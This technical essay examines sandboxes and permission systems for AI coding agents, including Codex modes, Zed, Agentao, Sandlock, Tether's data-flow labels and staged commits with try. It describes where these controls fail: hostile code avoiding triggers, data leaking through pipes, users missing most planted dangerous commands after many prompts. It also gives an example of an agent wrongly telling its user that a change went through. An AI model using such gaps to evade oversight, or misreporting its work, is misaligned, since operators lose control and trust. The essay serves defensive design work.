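
If Ana wants to leave the server running all day, the sandbox would have to check its changes periodically. Lamprou and colleagues list this kind of streaming, in which the caller handles a program's effects as they occur, as a useful but nonessential addition to their design. The sandbox can read the upper directory during a run, but committing from it is risky because this would change the lower directory while the overlay is mounted. To avoid this, the sandbox would have to stop the server, commit the files, mount a new overlay and restart the server.

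In-line enforcement is simpler for a development server. A Landlock rule could let the server write directly to its cache directory and nowhere else. The operator could no longer discard those writes, but the server can rebuild its cache.

### What the agent still has in its context

Discarding a command's files also leaves its output in place. By default, `try` passes output straight to the terminal or the agent. If a command prints a login token, the token stays in the model's context after the sandbox discards the command's files. If the model runs on another company's servers, the token has also left the machine.

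A runtime can prevent this by withholding the output until the write check finishes, as Speculator does with text for the screen. This adds little delay for an agent, because many runtimes already return output only when the command ends.

Tether's labels are reliable only if the runtime withholds the output of denied commands. When Tether denies an action, it leaves the labels unchanged, because it treats a denied action as having no effect. Suppose a command prints a file labeled Secret and the monitor denies the read. The label of the agent's context doesn't rise. If the runtime returned the text anyway, the agent would have the secret while its context was still labeled Public, and the rules would later allow uploads that they should block.

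Harmless output can cause a different problem, because it may describe files that no longer exist. Suppose an agent runs this command to change the port from 8000 to 9000:

```
sed -i s/8000/9000/ config.json && cat config.json
```

The output shows port 9000. The exit check then discards the edit, so the real file still has 8000, but the output remains in the model's context. In its next step, the agent may set up another program to connect to port 9000. When the connection fails, it may look for a network fault, or it may tell Ana that it has changed the port.

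The command succeeds with exit code 0, and the sandbox then discards its file changes. If the runtime passes that exit code on unchanged, the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. An ordinary failed command rarely causes this confusion, because its output usually includes an error.

The runtime should therefore return a message about the discard along with the output, or in its place. For Ana's release script, a useful message would be:

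```
All file changes from this command were discarded, because the
policy does not allow new files in .git/hooks.
version.txt contains 1.4 again.
Not reversed: 1 web request to chat.example.com,
1 connection to the database server on localhost.
```

The last two lines matter because an agent told only that its files were discarded may conclude that the command had no effect. The runtime could also delete the command's original output from the context, but that output may contain an error message or test result the agent needs.

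In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, agents recovered far more often from a denial when it came with an explanation. This suggests that such a message would help, but the experiment didn't test successful actions that a sandbox later reversed. Tether's replayed runs can't show whether a message would help in that case either.

### Harmful content in a permitted file

Discarding a command's files can undo a harmful edit, but only if the policy rejects that edit. Suppose Ana's agent is allowed to edit `login.js`, which checks customers' passwords. No rule about paths or data flow can distinguish a tidier version of the file from one that also accepts an empty password.

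Staging still helps here because it keeps the old and new versions side by side until someone has compared them. A test that tries to log in with an empty password would catch this change, and a person or a language model could also find it by reading the code. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether's tracer with a trusted classifier, a model that would map the content to an abstract action that could be checked against the policy. Ana could then write a rule against edits that weaken a login check, but the rule would be only as reliable as the classifier.

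Runs with such edits are among those that Sistla and colleagues classed as needing a judgment about content. Of the runs outside Tether's main results that they could replay faithfully, this class made up 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. They introduce the runs involving databases and background processes as part of the rest of this group, but then give their shares as "another 36.3%" of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs.

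The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the second pair of figures is a share of all the runs they analyzed or only of those left after removing the first group. On the narrower reading, the rules would reach

(1 − 0.282) × 36.3% ≈ 26.1% of the analyzed runs in MonitoringBenchHonest

(1 − 0.221) × 71.5% ≈ 55.7% of those in LinuxArena.

Databases and background processes matter much more in LinuxArena, because its environments run several services at once. Intercepting a run also doesn't show that it is harmful, because the same rule would trigger on a legitimate database migration and on one that deletes the customer table.

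## How well do all-or-nothing sandboxes suit agent work?

Some all-or-nothing sandboxes fix an agent's permissions for a whole session. Others accept or reject all of a command's writes together. Both designs are easy to explain, but they cause trouble when an almost entirely harmless task needs one thing the sandbox doesn't allow.

### Three modes for a whole session

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in one of three sandbox modes. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes them as follows:

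| Mode | What the sandbox allows |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | No filesystem or network restrictions |

Subprocesses such as package managers and test runners inherit the same limits. A separate setting, the approval policy, controls whether Codex may ask to exceed them. With `on-request`, it asks the user first. With `never`, it can do only what the mode allows, so an unattended run doesn't stop to wait for an answer.

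Suppose Ana leaves Codex running overnight in `workspace-write`, with prompts turned off, to add a charting package to her site. `npm install` has to contact `registry.npmjs.org` and write to npm's download cache in `/home/ana/.npm`. The mode allows neither, so the installation fails. The next evening, Ana may choose full access instead. Every command in the session, including every package's installation script, can then read her SSH keys, write anywhere she can and contact any server, although the task needed only one host and one extra directory.

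OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends full access to users who want Codex to edit files and run commands with network access without prompting, but it also describes ways to grant narrower permissions. Ana can turn on the network in `workspace-write` and use a proxy, which is off by default, to limit connections to listed domains. She can also add the cache to the writable directories. With these settings, the overnight installation would probably have worked.

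Codex users can avoid choosing between failure and full access, but only if someone foresees what the task needs. Anthropic describes the sandbox in its agent, Claude Code, as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability.

Codex also has rules that let commands with a chosen prefix run outside the sandbox. OpenAI says this is often better than broadly expanding access. For `npm install` it would be worse, because every package's installation scripts would also run outside the sandbox. Allowing one host and one directory would give those scripts much less access.

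OpenAI is stricter with its own use of Codex. *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration that permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The configuration also makes all of `~/development` writable, so developers don't have to add each project separately, but an agent working on one project can then damage the others.

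### Asking for one path or one host

Zed, a code editor with its own agent, lets the agent request wider access for a single command. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands can by default read most of the filesystem and write to the open project and a temporary location, but they can't use the network. If a command needs more, the agent can ask for access to particular hosts or paths, for unrestricted writes, or to run the command without the sandbox. It has to give a reason, which appears in the approval prompt. The user can approve the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

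The agent would request access to `registry.npmjs.org` and `/home/ana/.npm` for the charting package. Ana could approve both for this command only, and her SSH directory would stay protected from writes.

Even in Zed, an agent that needs a little more access must sometimes request unrestricted access. Users can't make Git's own files writable inside the sandbox, which stops a malicious package from installing a hook. But `git commit` has to write to the same directory, so an agent presumably has to ask to run it without the sandbox. On Windows, Zed can't limit network access to particular hosts, so an agent that needs one host must request access to all of them. On macOS and Linux, the limit depends on a web proxy, so programs that ignore proxy settings may fail even after the user has approved the host.

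*Agentao* applies a similar idea to all of an agent's tools, including file editing and web access. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a runtime that allows each tool call, denies it or asks the user. It also has session-wide modes, but more specific rules can override much of what they specify. The runtime works through these steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. Deny the call if it is on a fixed list of unsafe actions, or if the mode is read-only and the tool can make changes.
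2. Deny it if it matches a prohibition for this particular run.
3. Apply the first matching rule from the user or the surrounding application.
4. Apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
5. Ask if the tool is marked as needing confirmation. Otherwise allow the call.

The runtime applies prohibitions for the run before general rules, so a broad permission Ana wrote months ago can't override a restriction she set for today's task. The last step is more permissive, because the runtime allows a call if no rule covers the tool and its developer forgot to mark it as needing confirmation.

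For a shell tool, this decision has the same weakness as any check made before a command runs. If the verdict on `sh delete.sh` were "ask", Ana would see the same two words that hid the deletion before. Jin and colleagues therefore include an optional sandbox for shell commands to limit what an approved command can do.

### Permissions that change between steps

An agent's needs also change during a task. Installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow usually don't. Wang and Zheng let the program that runs the agent attach a function to Sandlock, which Sandlock calls when selected events occur. For a project tested with the program `jest`, the function could be:

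```python
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("jest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0
```

`execve` is the system call that starts a program. When `jest` starts, the function empties the list of permitted network destinations, and the 0 causes Sandlock to let the program start. The restriction lasts for the rest of the run, and the agent doesn't need to restart anything.

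Hostile code can avoid the trigger by never starting a program called `jest`, but it then keeps only the permissions it had during installation, so those permissions must be acceptable even if they are never tightened. Tightening also can't be undone, so if a package turns out to be missing during the tests, the runtime has to start a new sandbox with network access to install it.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages that run with different permissions and pass data through a pipe. Wang and Zheng designed this to defend against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when one process can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Suppose an agent has to publish the number of servers in a company's confidential inventory. One stage reads the inventory without network access and prints the count. The next stage receives the count and can use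 the network, but it can't open the inventory even if an attacker takes it over.

But an attacker who takes over the stage that reads the inventory can put the whole file into the pipe. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock restricts what each stage can access but not what the stages pass to each other. Tether's labels would help here because they follow the data through pipes. Whoever writes the pipeline must also divide the task correctly, which is difficult if the agent decides on its next step only after seeing the result of the last one.

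Codex has a simpler division into two fixed phases when it runs on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI, a setup phase installs the project's dependencies with network access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This suits projects that list all their dependencies in advance, but an agent that discovers it needs another package can't download it unless the user has enabled internet access.

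### How carefully people answer prompts

Finer permissions usually mean more questions for the user, and people get worse at answering them as the number grows. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A sandbox that prompts users about every extra path could therefore protect less in practice than its design suggests.

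People may be more careful when they are asked to approve larger decisions less often. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are also a matter of taste, so users have more reasons to reject them, but the difference still supports reviewing the finished changes once per task over approving dozens of commands.

Many users also choose to see fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

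These figures come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts. They don't measure how often people switch sandboxes off, because skipping prompts and removing a sandbox are separate choices. OpenAI's and Zed's documentation doesn't give figures for how often that happens either. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces approval fatigue but doesn't report a measurement. The claim is plausible because routine commands need no prompt.

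There is equally little evidence on whether sandboxes make agents fail more tasks. The most useful test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the sandbox on and off, but neither company's documentation reports such a test. In Wang and Zheng's trials, the build tools ran under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary directories, so an operator who forgets to grant that access can break an ordinary build.

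Two other results are related to the question but don't answer it. Anthropic reports that business users of Auto Mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, but those users chose Auto Mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a Python version of Codex with the same three levels of access. It solved 42.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, while the original solved 47.5%. This compares two implementations, so it can't isolate the effect of a sandbox.

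### One verdict for everything a command wrote

A similar choice arises when a command ends. In the invented `npm install`, Ana's policy allowed 7,902 of the 7,904 changes and denied two, an edit to `.npmrc` and a new Git hook. The sandbox could respond in three ways:

| Response | Ana's files afterwards | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discard everything | As they were before the command | She doesn't have the charting package, and repeating the command will probably fail the same way |
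| Apply only the permitted changes | The new packages are there, but `.npmrc` and the hooks are unchanged | The malicious package is now in `node_modules` |
| Hold everything for review | As they were, with the changes kept separately | Someone has to examine the changes |

Applying only the permitted changes is the most dangerous response here, even though it looks like a good compromise. The two denied files are evidence that one of the packages is malicious. If the sandbox drops them and keeps the other 7,902 changes, it removes that evidence from the project but leaves the package, which can run when Ana next starts her application.

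If a legitimate package such as Husky had created the hook, Ana could reasonably keep the installation and leave the hook out. Likewise, some of Tether's false alarms came from package installations that changed a protected file, and dropping that one change might have saved the rest of the run.

A policy could separate these cases by having two kinds of denial:

- **Drop** leaves out one change and commits the others.
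- **Reject** discards the whole run.

Ana might discard a new file in an unfamiliar cache directory but reject any run that edits `.npmrc` or adds a hook. To keep Husky, she would need an exception for its hooks. She still has to judge in advance which changes are suspicious, but she doesn't lose the whole installation over a harmless extra file.

Holding the changes avoids an immediate decision. Sandlock has a setting for this, and `try` can store a run under a name. Holding changes makes sense when an unattended agent produces something the rules don't cover, as long as the agent can do other work until someone reviews the result.

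### How `try` applies part of a run

At the end of a run, `try` lets users apply, inspect or discard the changes, with discard as the default. Users can also choose in advance with `-y`, which applies everything, or `-n`, which discards everything. The option `-E` excludes paths that match a pattern, and `-I` includes only those that match.

In their review draft, Lamprou and colleagues explain that `try` excludes a change by deleting its entry from the upper directory. Deleting the entry for an edited file makes the original visible again, and deleting a whiteout makes the deleted file reappear.

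If a command makes a change the user didn't anticipate, `try` keeps it with `-E`, which excludes only the changes the user specifies, and drops it with `-I`, which includes only those the user specifies. Using `-I` is safer against an attack but more likely to leave out a file that the kept files need.

The draft is inconsistent about when the filters take effect. According to its list of options, they apply at the end of a run, but in one example `-I` also prevents `npm install` from reading `.npmrc` during the run. Anyone who wants to hide a secret should test `-I` first or use `-i`, which is specifically for hiding files.

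### Files that belong together

Files that a program writes in one run may depend on each other. Committing all the changes gives the state the program produced, and discarding them all leaves the project as it was before the run. Committing only some of them may leave the project in a state that no run of the program would have produced.

Ana's policy can cause this because it allows her agent to create and change files in the project but not delete them. If the agent renames `routes/cart.js` to `routes/basket.js`, the exit check reports one created file, which the policy allows, and one deleted file, which it denies. A partial commit then leaves both files in the project. If Ana's server loads every file in `routes`, it will load the same code twice and may fail to start.

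A partial commit can break a package installation in a similar way. npm lists the packages a project needs in `package.json`, and the lock file has to match this list. If a policy protects `package.json` but lets npm change the lock file, the two files may no longer match after a partial commit. When they don't, `npm ci`, which many teams use to install packages on their servers, stops with an error.

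A partial commit can therefore leave a program half-installed, just as in-line enforcement can. The damage can also be harder to notice, because no write failed during the installation and the installer reported success to the agent.

A partial commit avoids this problem if it meets the following condition for any two changes x and y:

if x is in C and x needs y, then y is in C.

An upper directory contains files but no record of how they are related. The log from `try -t` helps a little by showing that a program read one file before writing another. But npm writes both of its files from the same data in memory, so it doesn't have to read one to write the other.

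Testing the filtered result is more practical. `try` can filter a run's changes, store those that remain and start another command on top of them. Ana could leave out the denied changes, run her tests against the result and commit only if they pass. The tests would probably reveal the duplicate route, but they might miss the mismatch between npm's files unless they included `npm ci`.

Lamprou and colleagues contrast `try` with transactional filesystems, which commit or revert changes to several files as a unit. They consider it an advantage that `try` can apply only some of the changes. This is an advantage when the results are separable, as when a script resizes 500 photographs and gets three wrong. For a package installation or a database, treating the files as a unit keeps them consistent, so it is usually safer to discard the whole run and use a different command.

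### Running more commands before anyone decides

An agent often needs the result of one command for the next. Lamprou and colleagues use a C program as an example. The first command below compiles a source file, and the second links the result with another compiled file:

```
try -N env1 gcc -c c.c -o c.o
try -N env2 -L env1 gcc a.o c.o -o b
```

`-N` stores a command's changes under a name without applying them. `-L env1` places the stored changes under the second command's overlay as an extra lower layer, so `gcc` finds `c.o` even though the real directory doesn't contain it. The second command's new changes go into `env2`.

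An all-or-nothing sandbox lets an agent finish a task while Ana is away and leaves her one set of changes to review. This can be quicker than reviewing each edit separately, because 20 edits to the same file appear as one changed file. But she may have to review a whole evening's work at once, and a refusal can waste more work.

Small refusal rates add up over a stack, as Auto Mode's false alarms do over a run. If the policy refuses 2% of commands, independently of one another, a stack of 20 has about a 33% chance of at least one refusal. The average loss of work depends on what the sandbox does after a refusal:

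| Method | Average loss per 20 commands |
|---|---|
| Check each command before the next one starts | 0.4 commands |
| Keep separate layers, and discard the refused one and all later ones | 3.7 commands |
| Merge all the changes, and discard everything | 6.6 commands |

The real refusal rate will differ, but the three methods will rank in the same order. Keeping the layers separate also preserves more history. If one command creates a Git hook and a later one deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the hook, but a merged layer would have no trace of it.

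A sandbox could also save some of the later work. If a log shows that a later command read nothing from the refused layer, that command's changes may still be valid. Lamprou and colleagues suggest this kind of dependency tracking for running shell commands in parallel, where the system must discard a command that started too early and used an outdated file. For an agent, the test would also have to cover the model's context, because the agent may have chosen the later command based on what the refused one printed, even if the two share no files.

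A reasonable compromise is to run the fixed rules after every command and leave only the human review until the end. If a command writes a forbidden hook, only that command's changes are lost, and Ana still reviews the project only once.

### When a hard boundary is the better choice

A few fixed modes are much easier to audit than a collection of exceptions. A security team can test each of Codex's three modes on every system it supports. If users can independently turn on 20 extra permissions, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and nobody will test them all. Permanent approvals also accumulate. If a user makes a directory writable for one task in March, it may still be writable in October.

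Fixed boundaries also require fewer approval prompts, and the figures on approval fatigue suggest that this improves safety. A sandbox that never grants access to SSH keys still blocks that access when the user is too tired to read prompts carefully.

The argument for a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, is strongest for hostile code. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead of Sandlock for services that run code from many customers, some of whom may be attackers. Commands under Sandlock share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let one customer's code reach another customer's data. Wang and Zheng estimate that a microVM takes about 100 milliseconds to start and Sandlock takes 6. Starting a new microVM for each of an agent's 200 commands would add about 20 seconds, but using a single microVM for the whole session would add only a tenth of a second.

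A hard outer boundary can also make it reasonable to give an agent full access inside it. When a Docker container blocks the kernel features that Codex's own sandbox needs, OpenAI recommends having the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. The agent can then install packages, start databases and delete files without asking, and Ana can review the finished work as ordinary code changes before copying it out.

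OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything available in the container, including the credentials Codex uses, and advises using this setup only with trusted repositories. If Ana doesn't trust a project, she would have to keep her own keys out of the container and restrict which hosts it can contact.
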